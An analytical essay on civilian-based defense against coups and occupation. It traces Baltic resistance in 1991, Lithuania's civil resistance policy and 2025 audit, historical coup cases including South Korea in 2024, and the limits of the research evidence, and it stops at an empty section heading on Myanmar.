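In Latvia, a survey in early December 1990 found that 47 percent of Russians wanted an independent state, 41 percent preferred more autonomy within the Soviet Union, and only 3 percent favored direct rule from Moscow. In March 1991, 60.7 percent of voters in Riga chose independence, although only 36.5 percent of the city's residents were Latvian. If Latvians made up the same share of voters and all voted yes, about 38 percent of the other voters must also have voted yes. That figure could be lower if Latvians turned out at a higher rate than others. In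 Estonia's referendum that month, about 950,000 of 1.15 million eligible people voted, and 203,000 of them voted no.

People's actions in January are better evidence than their answers to pollsters. The Latvian Ministry of Defence's *Adoption of the Declaration of Independence, the Barricades (1990–1991)* describes how a pro-Soviet committee invited Gorbachev to impose presidential rule. When the committee announced on January 15 that it had dissolved Latvia's government, only 8,000 to 10,000 people came to a rally in support, and its allies' threatened general strike failed. Most Russians stayed neutral or sympathized with the defenders, according to Eglitis. A Soviet-backed government would therefore have had few local people to staff it.

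### Did the planning decide the outcome?

Petrauskaite (2021), in *Nonviolent civil resistance against military force*, attributes Lithuania's success partly to strategy, leadership and planning. This is convincing for practical organization, such as the shifts at parliament and the use of a second transmitter, but much less so for the formal policy of civilian-based defense, because Lithuania adopted that policy after the January attacks had stopped. Latvia was still photocopying its plan when the August coup began.

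The split among Soviet leaders probably mattered more. On January 13 Boris Yeltsin, the head of the Russian parliament and Gorbachev's rival, recognized the sovereignty of the Baltic states and appealed to Russian soldiers not to attack the lawful governments there. Eglitis reports that paratroopers from Vitebsk then refused orders to move to Riga. In August the split decided the outcome, because the people who had ordered troops into the Baltic capitals lost power in Moscow.

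Foreign governments helped less consistently. During the 1990 blockade, the leaders of France and West Germany urged Lithuania to suspend its declaration of independence. Lithuania agreed to a 100-day moratorium, and Soviet oil began to flow again. After the January 1991 killings, members of the European Community threatened to break off relations with the Soviet Union, and Iceland recognized Lithuania in February. Wide recognition came only after the August coup failed.

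Baltic resistance influenced both factors. Yeltsin could more easily ask soldiers to disobey when the people in front of them were unarmed, and foreign governments were responding to pictures of tanks driving into civilians. If Lithuanians had shot at the paratroopers, Moscow would have had the pretext it was looking for. The evidence therefore best supports crediting nonviolent discipline, which Lithuania's parliament had been urging since March 1990, before Butkevicius had a department to run or a copy of Sharp's book.

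If the coup in Moscow had succeeded, the plans would have faced a real test. Lithuanian officials might have had to refuse orders for months while nearly all their fuel came from the attacker. They would also have needed public support, and in the spring a Lithuanian academic had told Sharp's delegation that people would show little enthusiasm for protecting an increasingly unpopular government.

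## What became of the Baltic plans after independence?

Lithuania kept developing civilian-based defense after it won recognition in September 1991. That month a Center for Nonviolent Action opened in Vilnius, with Miniotaite as its director. In 1992 the defense ministry, which Butkevicius now headed, and Sharp's Albert Einstein Institution sponsored a conference in the city on what the policy could offer the Baltic states. Officials from the Lithuanian, Latvian, Estonian and Swedish defense ministries attended. The conference called for a treaty under which the three Baltic countries would help any of them that was defending itself nonviolently.

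### The mutual-aid treaty

Butkevicius, by then out of office, and Bruce Jenkins wrote a draft between January and April 1995, with contributions from Sharp. It would have committed the three countries to make civilian-based defense part of their defense systems and to train officials, soldiers and the public in it. If one country came under threat, the other two would send nonmilitary help, such as diplomatic support, money, equipment, relief supplies and communications. Communications might have been the most valuable of these in a coup, because a transmitter in Latvia, for example, would have been out of reach of a junta in Vilnius.

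The draft also created a joint council, with committees to watch for threats, work out what resources the defense needed, and check that each country supplied its share. But all three presidents had to approve the council's plans, so a president considering a self-coup could have vetoed any plan that others might use against him. The draft did not specify who would decide whether a coup had taken place. If a president and a parliament each accused the other of a coup, the two neighboring governments would have had to choose whom to help.

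Officials in all three countries discussed translations of the draft, and Miniotaite reports that several senior officials reacted well. By mid-2001 the governments had not included it in their negotiations on security cooperation, and they never adopted it. They wanted NATO membership. Lithuania had applied in January 1994, five months after the last Russian troops left. The draft therefore offered Lithuania nonmilitary help from two small neighbors when it was already seeking a military guarantee from the United States and Western Europe.

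### Lithuania's 1996 law and the NATO years

Two proposals in Lithuania would have combined civilian-based defense with an army. In 1992 a group of scholars suggested organizing nonviolent resistance alongside military defense, under a separate Lithuanian Council for Civilian Defense. In 1993 experts from the Christian Democratic Party proposed a total defense in which citizens would turn to disobedience and non-cooperation after a military defeat.

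Lithuania's parliament drew on both in the Law on the Basics of National Security, which it passed on December 19, 1996. Under the law, the army fights, the state uses all its resources, and every citizen resists "by all means possible". The government must regularly train citizens in different kinds of resistance and give them the necessary equipment, and schools must teach the skills as part of compulsory education. The law's definition of "civil resistance" covers nonviolent resistance, disobedience and refusal to work with an unlawful administration, "as well as armed resistance", so in Lithuanian policy the term can include fighting.

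The Lithuanian government took almost four more years to decree a State Civil Resistance Training Center. The center opened in February 2001 and was to have ten employees, for a country of about three and a half million people. Its duties under an occupation included encouraging nonviolent and armed resistance. Miniotaite, who welcomed the law and the center, accepted that civilian-based defense had become a "safety belt" in case the army failed. She also doubted that this defense would work as well as it had in 1991, because inequality had grown and people trusted the state less.

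The three Baltic states joined NATO in 2004. According to Bankauskaitė and Šlekys's *Lithuania's Total Defense Review*, Lithuanian defense policy in those years narrowed to preparing soldiers for missions abroad. Politicians assumed that the public would know how to mobilize because it had done so before, and they spent less than 1 percent of GDP on defense. An article from Lithuania's military academy, *Pilietinis pasipriešinimas Lietuvos saugumo ir gynybos sistemoje* (2014), still counted the country among the few states that gave civil resistance an important role, which it had in law but hardly in the budget or schools.

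NATO membership addressed the danger of invasion much better than the draft treaty would have, but it did little about coups. The alliance's guarantee covers armed attack, and Greece remained a member after its colonels seized power in 1967.

### The return of interest after 2014

Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 changed Lithuanian defense policy, starting with the military. Parliament brought back conscription in 2015, and defense spending rose from 0.79 percent of GDP in 2014 to 2.52 percent in 2022. Debate about total defense did not pick up until 2018.

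On May 17, 2022, three months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Lithuania's parliament approved a strategy for preparing citizens for civil resistance. The Ministry of National Defence, which drafted it, described its three components as resilience, the will to resist, and practical skills in armed and civil resistance. The strategy covers civic education, historical memory and public information about threats, and assigns roles to voluntary organizations and Lithuanians abroad. It also committed the government to creating a Civil Resistance Service to coordinate this work.

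That November, parliament passed a new law on the Lithuanian Riflemen's Union, a state-controlled paramilitary organization. Bankauskaitė and Šlekys write that civic defense became the union's main function in 2023. Its annual budget was to rise from €2 million to €17 million within two years, and its membership from 10,000 to 50,000 within ten. They describe the union as a civilian component that would support the army in a crisis or war.

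### Can armed and unarmed resistance be combined?

Butkevicius had objected to this mixture before parliament wrote it into law. In a 1994 paper that Miniotaite quotes, he argued that civilian-based defense puts pressure on an occupier gradually and in a different way from fighting. It depends on demoralizing the occupier's troops and winning sympathy abroad, and continued shooting can ruin both. He wrote that a state that had switched to civilian resistance should declare this openly and treat anyone organizing further violence as a possible provocateur.

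He objected to using armed and civilian-based defense at the same time, but not to armed defense as a first stage, which his own orders of August 1991 had included. Miniotaite notes that other theorists thought the combination worst when both happened in the same place at the same time.

Supporters of total defense reply that a small country facing Russia needs every means it has. Non-cooperation gives no protection against a missile strike, which doesn't depend on anyone's obedience. Miniotaite herself found it understandable that the law gave civilian-based defense a supplementary role, since theorists had not explained how civilian-based defense would deal with so many kinds of threat. Partisans can also tie down troops until allied armies arrive, and the prospect of a long fight may deter an invasion. Events in Ukraine have strengthened the supporters' case. Russian soldiers killed hundreds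 of civilians in Bucha in 2022, and being unarmed did not keep people there safe.

The region's history also makes the public more receptive to the total-defense view. Baltic partisans known as the Forest Brothers fought Soviet rule for years after the Second World War. Bankauskaitė and Šlekys say that most Lithuanians associate the word "resistance" with armed struggle, even though nonviolent movements restored the country's independence.

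The reply is a good argument for including both kinds of resistance in a national plan, but it doesn't answer Butkevicius's point about a town where partisans shoot at patrols while clerks refuse orders. Soldiers there have reason to treat a clerk as a partisan's lookout, and they are less likely to listen to her.

Lithuania has made armed and unarmed resistance harder to separate by giving both to the Riflemen. The news site Alkas.lt quotes Laurynas Kasčiūnas, a leading member of parliament on defense, as saying that the riflemen would still contribute to armed resistance but would gain more powers to develop unarmed resistance. Some would train for territorial partisan units. An occupier could not tell from a membership list which members had trained to fight and which to hide archives, and would probably arrest them all.

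### The 2025 audit

The government planned to spend €114 million on the strategy between 2023 and 2025. The National Audit Office's *Preparation of Citizens of the Republic of Lithuania for Civil Resistance* (June 2025) examined the unarmed part. The Riflemen had taught civics in schools and taken part in exercises, but nobody had a plan for organizing unarmed resistance in a crisis or war. The defense ministry had produced a draft concept in December 2024, which was still going through consultation. Under that draft, the Riflemen would coordinate unarmed citizens and organize their support for the army.

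No single body was in charge. Parliament had told the government to lead the work and the National Security Commission to coordinate it, while a Council for Civil Resistance was to involve citizens and voluntary organizations. The auditors found that the government and the commission approved a plan for 2023–2025 but then did not coordinate the fifteen institutions carrying it out. The council first met on May 12, 2025, almost 17 months after its creation.

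The plan's targets were poor measures of progress. In 2024 institutions missed 20 of 89 targets and exceeded 37, some more than fivefold. Training took place in 31 of the country's 60 municipalities, and more than half of those who completed it did so in major cities. Of the people who finished the basic online course, 74 percent had been required to take it. Of the sixteen municipalities the auditors examined, thirteen had signed agreements with voluntary organizations, but only two had planned what those organizations would do in a war or an evacuation.

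These gaps are serious because the policy depends on people knowing in advance what to refuse. A payroll clerk could have completed every available course and still not have known which payments to stop or who would replace an arrested director.

### What had changed by late 2026

Training had clearly improved. ELTA's *Šiemet Lietuvoje daugiau nei 50 tūkst. asmenų gilino žinias pilietinio pasipriešinimo temomis*, a defense ministry release from December 2026, reports that more than 50,000 people, a little under 2 percent of Lithuania's population, completed courses between January and November.

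| Course | People, January–November 2026 | What it teaches |
|---|---|---|
| Basic course, 4.5 hours | Over 36,000 | Basics of civil resistance, citizens' rights and duties under emergency rule and martial law, what civilians should do in war, psychological preparation, first aid |
| Two courses of 8 hours, on hybrid threats and on resistance skills | 800 | Hostile intelligence services, disinformation, cyberattacks and energy security in one. Ways to resist an aggressor, based on Ukraine's experience, evacuation and survival skills in the other |
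| Courses for organizations with wartime tasks | Nearly 1,700 | Mobilization procedures |
| Online courses | Nearly 13,500 | Methods of civil resistance, mobilization, support for arriving allied troops |

The basic course had also reached well beyond the cities. The department that runs it held almost 1,300 sessions, with 355, or just over a quarter, in the municipalities of Vilnius, Kaunas and Klaipėda. The rural district of Pakruojis had 34. The online courses opened to people with impaired sight or hearing in May 2025.

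But a four-and-a-half-hour course that includes first aid leaves little time to practice refusing an order. Only 800 people took the longer courses, and some of them studied hybrid threats instead of resistance skills. The ministry's totals cover only attendance, so they do not show whether a tax office or a power company has agreed on what its staff would do.

The government's progress on planning is much less clear. The National Audit Office's *Auditor General* (2025) set out deadlines: the Riflemen were to have an action plan by the end of 2025, the government was to receive proposals for a coordinator by 2026, and planning for the use of volunteers could run until 2027. It is uncertain whether the first two deadlines were met. A successor plan for 2026–2030 was in draft by November 2025, as the auditors had recommended. Lietuvos verslo konfederacija, the country's business confederation,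 complained in *Dėl nacionalinės darbotvarkės „Lietuvos Respublikos piliečių rengimo pilietiniam pasipriešinimui strategija“ 2026–2030 m* (2025) that the draft lacked an overall vision and a system for reaching the strategy's goals. The auditors had criticized the previous plan in similar terms.

Lithuania's defense ministry has also worked on a National Civil Resistance Plan. It invited forty citizens to a workshop in Kaunas to discuss which forms of resistance people would accept. This was sensible, since a plan is useless if nobody is willing to follow it, but the ministry should have held the discussion when the strategy began in 2022.

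### Latvia and Estonia

Latvia and Estonia moved away from civilian-based defense sooner than Lithuania did. Latvia's Nonviolent Defense Center was active in 1991, but according to Miniotaite, the country's 1997 security concept and 1999 defense concept gave nonviolent resistance no role. Under Estonia's 1996 defense guidelines, the volunteer Defence League was to inform the public about "the methods of resistance without violence", but the country's 2001 security concept did not mention the subject.

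Both countries later adopted comprehensive defense, another name for total defense. *Baltics Left of Bang* (Bankauskaite, Berzins and colleagues, 2020) describes Estonia's version as strongly military. Estonia's defense strategy called for citizens to go on resisting in any territory the country lost, and for military planners to include guerrilla activity and resistance movements, partly because of what the Forest Brothers had achieved. The Defence League had 16,000 members, with another 10,000 in affiliated organizations. In a 2018 poll, 60 percent of Estonians said they were ready to help defend the country if it was attacked. Estonia's nonmilitary measures are mostly meant to make society harder to disrupt, for example by keeping the public informed and reducing inequality between regions.

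Latvia puts more emphasis on preparing the whole population than it did in the 1990s. It brought back conscription in 2023 and made national defense classes compulsory in secondary schools the following year. Artis Pabriks, then its defense minister, argued in 2019 that a people ready to defend the country would discourage any attacker, although he still regarded Latvian and allied forces as the main deterrent. Lithuania has done more than the other Baltic states to make unarmed resistance a separate policy, but the audit shows that it still had far to go in 2025.

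### RAND's study of Baltic resistance

American military planners took up the subject as well. Binnendijk and Kepe (2021), in *Civilian-Based Resistance in the Baltic States*, asked for the research organization RAND what civilians could contribute if an aggressor occupied one of the three countries. The US military's European Command sponsored the work. From earlier research on resistance they took five objectives that might help a country regain its independence:

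- imposing costs on the occupying force
- securing support from abroad
- denying the occupier political and economic consolidation
- reducing its capacity for repression
- maintaining and expanding popular support

They checked these objectives against armed resistance in the Baltic states from 1940 to 1955 and unarmed resistance from 1955 to 1991. They then used government documents, news reports and a research trip in September 2019 to see which of them current policies served.

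Binnendijk and Kepe's main conclusion is that civilians could make it easier for allied forces to retake occupied territory by helping those forces directly, competing with the occupier for public opinion, and keeping national political life going. Emergency plans for the economy could protect the population while denying the occupier food and energy. Binnendijk and Kepe recommend that allies help with information, infrastructure, civil defense training and joint exercises, and include civilians in their own military planning.

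The study's history shows that Baltic resisters pursued all five objectives, but not how much each contributed, because the partisans lost and the independence movement won as the Soviet state was collapsing. Its conclusion also depends on the allies' arrival. Bankauskaitė and Šlekys complain that American analysts in general focus on occupation and treat nonviolent action as "passive resistance", while Lithuanian experts are more concerned with deterring an attack.

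The study partly supports Butkevicius on mixed resistance. Binnendijk and Kepe want civilians to help the armed struggle, which he would have opposed under an occupation. But they also call a clear division between military and civilian roles "critical" for protecting vulnerable people, and want civilians to be able to choose tasks based on how much risk they will accept. The Riflemen's double role makes it difficult to divide military and civilian roles clearly.

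### Do the plans still cover a coup?

Lithuania's legal texts have always covered more than invasion, but its recent preparations are mostly for a foreign attack.

| Document | What would justify resistance |
|---|---|
| Constitution, 1992 | A forcible attack on independence, territory or the constitutional order |
| Christian Democrats' proposal, 1993 | Military defeat, occupation or "unconstitutional seizure of the government" |
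| Draft Baltic treaty, 1995 | Military attack, attempted coups, unconstitutional changes of government, terrorism, coercion by other governments |
| Law on the Basics of National Security, 1996 | Assault, or an attempt to violate the country's territory or constitutional order |
| Decree on the training center, 2000 | Aggression and occupation |
| Civil resistance strategy, 2022 | Foreign armed attack in its opening clause |

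The Lithuanian Government's text of the 2022 strategy names the constitution and the 1996 law among its legal bases, so it does not exclude resistance to a coup. A Lithuanian official who refused a junta's orders would have good legal grounds, but would lack the practical part of Sharp and Jenkins's program, such as triggers written for a coup and a list of orders to refuse. The parliamentary resolution of February 1991, which Miniotaite found still in force ten years later, had a trigger, but that trigger was a Soviet occupation.

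Some of the current training would also be useful against a coup. People who know the difference between a state of emergency and martial law can more easily notice when a president exceeds his powers, and a course on disinformation may help them recognize a forged decree. The emphasis on Russia is reasonable, since Lithuania has no recent history of military rule and has a hostile neighbor with a large army.

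The weakness is that organizations tied to the military would lead the resistance. The department that runs the courses belongs to the defense ministry, and the Riflemen are supposed to coordinate unarmed citizens in support of the army. If Lithuanian officers carried out a coup, or a government used the army in a self-coup, the attackers might control the organization responsible for resisting them. The scholars' 1992 proposal for a separate civilian council would have reduced this danger if the council had answered to someone other than the defense minister.

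## How often has non-cooperation defeated coups, and does preparation help?

No country, including Lithuania, has faced a coup with a full civilian-based defense in place, so the limited evidence on non-cooperation comes almost entirely from people who improvised. Aslan and Özkan (2023) searched existing coup datasets for every case in which civilians mobilized to resist a military coup and found 19. The University of Illinois's Cline Center lists 943 attempts to overthrow at least one branch of a national government between 1945 and 2019. The two counts use different criteria, but a rough comparison suggests that civilians openly resist about one coup attempt in fifty.

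### Berlin, Algiers and Moscow

Sharp and Jenkins rely on three cases. In the first, irregular units of ex-soldiers occupied Berlin for Wolfgang Kapp in March 1920 while the regular army stayed neutral. Civil servants refused Kapp's orders, qualified people refused to serve as his ministers, and the central bank would not give him money. A general strike, which Zunes puts at up to 12 million workers nationwide, cut off Berlin's gas, water and power. But the final pressure on Kapp came from an armed force, Berlin's Security Police, which demanded his resignation on March 17. Kapp's forces killed several hundred people. In the Ruhr, the strike grew into an armed workers' uprising, which the army crushed after Kapp had gone.

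Much of the refusal in Algiers in 1961 came from inside the armed forces. Pilots flew two-thirds of the transport planes out of Algeria, and others blocked airfields or pretended to have mechanical trouble, which made an airborne attack on Paris much harder. Soldiers in some regiments set up committees outside the chain of command, according to Choose Democracy's *Case Study*. Ten million workers in France joined a one-hour strike, and the government cut off money and shipping to Algeria. On April 25, de Gaulle also ordered loyal troops to fire on the rebels. Sharp and Jenkins say the order was unnecessary because refusal had already undermined the revolt. They are probably right about the order, but the rebels also knew that most of the French army had not joined them.

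In Moscow in August 1991, Boris Yeltsin, Russia's elected president, climbed onto a tank and called for an unlimited general strike. Some coal miners struck, but most people went to work. The important refusals came from smaller groups. State television showed Yeltsin's speech on the evening news, and printers at the newspaper *Izvestia* refused to print an edition that left out his declaration. Thousands of people surrounded the Russian parliament. The heads of the paratroops and the air force refused to help storm it, and so did the commander of Alpha Group, the KGB's assault unit.

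Many journalists at the time blamed the coup's failure on the plotters' incompetence. The plotters had not arrested Yeltsin, and their nominal leader's hands shook at a televised press conference. But some of what looked like incompetence was disobedience. A junta will seem badly organized if its censor lets a hostile speech through and its broadcasters keep failing to make the cuts it asks for.

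### What Roberts and Zunes found

In his 1975 article, Roberts compared Kapp's coup with the Algiers revolt. He thought the leaders of both had expected the public to rally to them and lost heart when it didn't. In such cases, he wrote, as quoted by Zunes, "even token civilian opposition can have a disproportionate effect". He also found that resisters did not need a common ideology as long as they agreed on which government was lawful, and that conscripts were especially open to civilian pressure. Both findings also fit the later coup attempt in Moscow.

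Roberts compared two coups that had both failed, so he could identify what they had in common but not whether successful coups lacked it. He ended by calling for a wider historical survey, but according to Zunes, nobody attempted one across countries for more than forty years.

Zunes chose two countries to illustrate each of six situations.

| Situation | Cases | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Reversing a coup that had taken power | Soviet Union 1991, Thailand 1992 | Coup leaders gave up power |
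| Stopping a coup in progress | France 1961, Argentina 1987 | Coup failed |
| Defending a new democracy | Bolivia 1979, Burkina Faso 2015 | Coup failed |
| Uprising against a dictator, whom the army then removed | Venezuela 1958, Mali 1991 | Elected civilians took over |
| The same, followed by a second coup | Sudan 1985 and 1989, Egypt 2011 and 2013 | The second coup succeeded |
| Unsuccessful resistance | Honduras 2009, Maldives 2012 | Coup succeeded |

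In eight of these countries people were resisting a coup rather than a dictator, and they won in six. Zunes decided in advance how many cases of each kind to include, so six in eight is not a success rate. He left out several other coups, including Spain in 1981, Haiti in 1991, Venezuela in 2002 and Turkey in 2016. He writes that in some of the omitted cases, politicians, other soldiers or foreign governments reversed the coup with little help from the public.

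He found that every successful campaign combined large demonstrations with non-cooperation, although only a small minority of the population took an active part. Nearly all of them won within three to sixteen days. The exception was Thailand, where people believed the junta's promise to leave and so mobilized only after it had ruled for more than a year. In the two campaigns that failed, civilians had fronted the coup and given it legal cover, which let opponents of the ousted president, at home and abroad, treat the takeover as lawful.

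Zunes concludes that civil resistance was "by far the most critical factor" in the coups' collapse, but his cases do not support so strong a claim. In Burkina Faso, the presidential guard carried out the coup. The regular army at first waited to see what would happen, then marched on the capital and arrested the coup's leaders. The protests and strikes may well have persuaded the army to act, but the guard was armed, and the coup probably would not have ended within a week if no soldiers had opposed it.

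### What the statistical studies measure

Naunihal Singh, however, reports in Good Authority that public opinion had no effect on whether coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 succeeded. He assumed that democracies, one-party regimes and governments with fast-growing economies were fairly popular, and found that coups against them were as likely to succeed as coups against other governments. Participants in ten coup attempts in Ghana told him they had given little thought to how civilians would react. He adds that most coups are over before civilians can mobilize.

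Singh had no opinion polls for most countries, so he guessed at popularity from growth rates and types of government. Disliking a coup is also different from refusing to work for it. A central banker who blocks a junta's payments may change the outcome even where the public is indifferent, and Singh's variables would not measure that. His result seriously undermines the expectation that an unpopular coup will fail by itself, but it is much weaker evidence about organized refusal, which was absent from nearly all his cases.

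Studies of protest are limited in a different way, because the protests they cover usually come before the coup. Johnson and Thyne's *Squeaky Wheels and Troop Loyalty* examined coup attempts from 1951 to 2005 and found that protests against a sitting government encourage coups, especially if they are nonviolent or near the capital. Protests make the government look illegitimate and help plotters coordinate. Peace Science Digest's *How Domestic Protests Influence Coups* describes nonviolent protests as six times as effective as violent ones at bringing about a coup, though the absolute risk in any one year could still be small.

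This is a risk for a country that wants its citizens to be good at mass protest, because the same skills can give an army the opportunity to seize power, as they did in Egypt and Thailand. It is not evidence about protests against a coup. Civilians also turn out in support of coups. The Baker Institute's *Civilian Support for Military Coups Isn't a Bug* describes how they may help to instigate a coup or consolidate it afterwards. In January 2023, supporters of Jair Bolsonaro seized Brazil's Congress after weeks of calling on the military to keep his elected successor out of office. Crowd size alone would not distinguish them from people resisting a coup, such as those outside the Russian parliament.

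Mobilization may matter more for what follows a coup. *Popular Mobilization Makes Democracy More Likely After a Coup*, published by Political Violence at a Glance, presents research covering 1950 to 2019 and argues that leaders who face a threat of mass protest after a coup have reason to offer reforms, while leaders who don't can rely on repression. The article acknowledges that coups and mobilization may have common causes.

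### Chenoweth's figures

Erica Chenoweth, a Harvard political scientist, maintains the best-known dataset of mass campaigns to remove a national leadership or win independence. Chenoweth's 2020 article *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* counts 628 such campaigns between 1900 and 2019, 325 of them overwhelmingly nonviolent. Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025) reports that 65 percent of nonviolent campaigns succeeded in the 1990s, but fewer than 34 percent have since 2010. Wilmot (2021) cites Chenoweth's finding that the success rate of armed campaigns had fallen even lower, to 8 percent.

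Chenoweth attributes the decline partly to fewer defections, especially among security forces. Governments now train soldiers and police not to sympathize with crowds, purge officers they distrust, and bring in foreign troops, as Bahrain did from Saudi Arabia. Movements have also come to rely too much on street protest. Breza Race Maksimovic and Jamila Raqib make the same criticism in *Does Nonviolent Action Still Work?* (2026) and want movements to rebuild non-cooperation. Raqib directs the institution that Sharp founded, so one would expect this conclusion from her, but Zunes's cases support it.

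Most of these campaigns faced governments that had been in power for years, so the 34 percent figure doesn't measure the chance of defeating a coup. The original version of the dataset counted successes up to a year after a campaign's peak. People resisting a coup have much less time, but they face a weaker opponent. The original dataset also left out campaigns with fewer than 1,000 participants, so it missed movements that a government crushed before they could grow.

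Chenoweth's best-known finding is that governments almost always yield when 3.5 percent of the population takes part in a campaign's largest event. In the Soviet Union that would have meant about ten million people, but the 1991 coup collapsed with hundreds of thousands on the streets.

The decline in defections is more relevant to self-coups than to sudden seizures of power. A president planning a self-coup may have had years to promote loyal commanders, whereas a faction that seizes the capital overnight has had no time to purge the rest of the army.

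### Weak coups may attract resistance

All of this evidence has a selection problem. People are more willing to resist a coup that already looks likely to fail, so resistance and failure can occur together even if resistance has no effect. In a hypothetical set of 100 coups, 50 are weak and fail 80 percent of the time, and 50 are strong and fail 20 percent of the time. Civilians resist 20 of the weak coups but only 5 of the strong ones, and their resistance changes nothing. The resisted coups still fail 68 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for the others.

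| Coups | Number | Number that fail | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, with resistance | 20 | 16 | 80 percent |
| Strong, with resistance | 5 | 1 | 20 percent |
| All with resistance | 25 | 17 | 68 percent |
| Weak, without resistance | 30 | 24 | 80 percent |
| Strong, without resistance | 45 | 9 | 20 percent |
| All without resistance | 75 | 33 | 44 percent |

Someone who saw only the totals would conclude that resistance had raised the failure rate by 24 percentage points.

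The data are also biased in the other direction, because the weakest coups collapse within an hour or two, before anyone can organize against them, and datasets record them as failures without resistance. Nobody knows which bias is larger.

A refusal is better evidence that non-cooperation defeated a coup if it came when the coup still looked strong. Berlin is a good case by this standard, because civil servants refused Kapp's orders while the lawful government was fleeing and the army stood aside. Thailand in 1992 is another, because the junta had governed for over a year and most foreign governments had accepted it. In Moscow, Alpha Group's commander refused only hours before the planned attack, when the crowd was large and other commanders had already dropped out. His decision was crucial, but it was partly a judgment about who was winning.

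### South Korea, December 2024

South Korea's self-coup lasted about six hours, and later trials produced unusually detailed testimony about who did what. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law at about 10:30 p.m. on December 3, 2024. Soon afterwards, a military decree banned all political activity, including the National Assembly's. The constitution gave the president no power to impose such a ban, and 151 of the Assembly's 300 members could still force him to lift martial law.

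The Assembly made the legal position clear. Some members climbed the perimeter fence after police closed the gates, and aides piled furniture against the doors to slow the soldiers inside the building. At about 1 a.m., all 190 members present, including 18 from Yoon's own party, voted to end martial law. After that, every officer and official knew that the order had lost whatever legal basis it had. Yoon lifted it at about 4:30 a.m.

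The crowd made that vote easier to hold. Thousands of people came to the Assembly in the middle of the night, some after opposition leader Lee Jae-myung appealed for help in a live broadcast from his car. They argued with police, helped members over the fence and stood in front of military vehicles. They could not have kept out special forces who were willing to shoot, but they made using force riskier and filmed what the soldiers did. The main militant union federation called a general strike only after the vote, so a strike did not help reverse the decree.

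Soldiers and officials contributed mostly by acting slowly. An officer at the Capital Defense Command held up the special forces' helicopters because nobody would tell him the purpose of the flight, and they arrived about forty minutes late. Another officer testified that he told reinforcements to wait on the far side of a bridge. The Constitutional Court later found that Yoon had ordered commanders to drag legislators out of the building, but the troops never did so. A senior Justice Ministry official resigned that night rather than attend a meeting on martial law.

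The helicopter delay may have been the most important of these acts. With another forty minutes, troops could have reached the chamber before enough members were there to vote. The officer responsible followed ordinary procedure for restricted airspace, which is close to what Sharp and Jenkins ask of officials.

The Assembly impeached Yoon on December 14, and on April 4, 2025, the Constitutional Court unanimously removed him from office. The judges said the Assembly had been able to vote quickly to lift martial law because citizens resisted and soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly. In February 2026 a Seoul trial court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection and his defense minister, Kim Yong-hyun, to 30 years. A month earlier another panel had sentenced former prime minister Han Duck-soo to 23 years for his part. All three could appeal. Han's sentence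 matters most for future coups, because senior officials can see from it that going along with a president can be as dangerous as refusing.

The selection problem applies here too. Yoon had low approval ratings and a hostile legislature, and he sent a few hundred soldiers to the Assembly, many of whom did not know why they were there. A better organized self-coup might have survived the same resistance. But the delays and the rush to the Assembly came before the vote, when nobody could know that martial law would end by morning, so people were not joining a side they knew would win.

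### Is there evidence that preparation helps?

Sharp and Jenkins argue that if improvised resistance can defeat a coup, planned resistance should do better. This inference is natural but goes beyond the evidence. Among Zunes's cases, only the Baltic states had extensive planning beforehand, so the others cannot show what planning adds. Improvisation also has an advantage, because plotters cannot study the resistance plan in advance.

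Zunes rated how well each movement planned and coordinated during the struggle. Among the movements that won, he rated planning as high in Thailand and Bolivia but only moderate in France, Argentina and Burkina Faso. He also rated it as moderate in Honduras, where the movement lost. He knew the outcomes when he gave the ratings, which would tend to make the winners look better organized, so the weak relationship between planning and success is a little surprising. But there are too few cases to prove anything either way.

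The evidence for prior organization is better. In Bolivia and Burkina Faso, people revived networks from recent campaigns for democracy and quickly defeated coups. Aslan and Özkan compared eight cases in which civilians resisted with six in which they did not. Two conditions mattered most for whether resistance emerged. The leadership under attack had to resist, and its supporters had to be able to mobilize in the capital and the largest cities. The study does not explain whether resistance succeeds, but civilian-based defense requires people to resist, and a country can work on both conditions in advance, for example by keeping a line of succession and ties between unions.

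Organization is not enough, however. Honduras had a relatively strong civil society, but its resistance still failed when it faced assassinations and a takeover that many people considered legal.

People can also carry experience from one place to another. In Leningrad in August 1991, a man who had helped guard the Lithuanian parliament in January showed others how to build sturdier barricades. Soviet citizens had learned to publish underground and improvise equipment during decades of censorship, and radio amateurs used parts from vacuum cleaners and a garbage bin to keep the Russian parliament on the air. None of them had trained to resist a coup, but they had practiced the necessary skills for other reasons, which may prepare people more dependably than a course they take once.

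South Korea had prepared in a similarly indirect way. Its constitution contained a simple rule about who could end martial law, older citizens remembered the military governments of the 1970s and 1980s, and opposition politicians had been warning since the summer that Yoon might declare martial law. When he did, legislators knew where to go and what to vote on. This supports having clear triggers and legal rules, but not drills specifically.

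There is very little evidence on training itself. Harvard Magazine reports that Chenoweth and other researchers have found that organizational leadership and skills training sometimes matter more than money to a movement's success. This finding concerns campaigns in general rather than resistance to coups, and groups that can organize training may also be stronger in other ways. The magazine also describes how the civil rights strategist James Lawson spent months visiting people at home before an action and trained volunteers who held firm under attack. Lawson's students were preparing for sit-ins on dates they chose, whereas a payroll clerk who takes a course on resisting coups may wait thirty years for one or never see one.

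Existing organizations, clear rules and practical skills probably help, but the benefit of a national anti-coup program is still a guess. That guess is reasonable for inexpensive measures, such as a succession list or a second transmitter, but weaker for an expensive program whose main measurable result is how many people attended.

### What a fair test would need

A fair test would start from all coup attempts, including those that nobody resisted. Powell and Thyne's list, which they have updated through an attempt in Niger on August 29, 2026, would be a good basis. Researchers would have to add self-coups such as Yoon's, which the list's definition of a coup excludes. For each attempt, they would record what people had done to prepare to resist and how strong the coup was initially, judged by the plotters' rank, their troops in the capital, and whether they had captured the head of government.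 They would also need an hour-by-hour record of who refused what, to separate refusals that weakened a coup from those that followed its collapse.

Even then there would be too few cases. Suppose preparation had a large effect, raising the share of coups that fail from 50 to 70 percent. Researchers would need about 93 coups in prepared countries and 93 in similar unprepared ones to have a four-in-five chance of detecting that effect at the usual level of statistical significance. There have been no coups in fully prepared countries so far, and there would continue to be none if preparation successfully deterred them.

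Researchers could test smaller claims much sooner. Lithuania, which already trains people municipality by municipality, could choose by lottery which public offices receive a course first. Some months later, an exercise could give trained and untrained offices the same improper order, perhaps to transfer money on the signature of someone with no authority. Observers would record how many employees asked for the order's legal basis, how many refused, and how long each office took to find out who was lawfully in charge.

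## Why did mass refusal not reverse Myanmar's 2021 coup?

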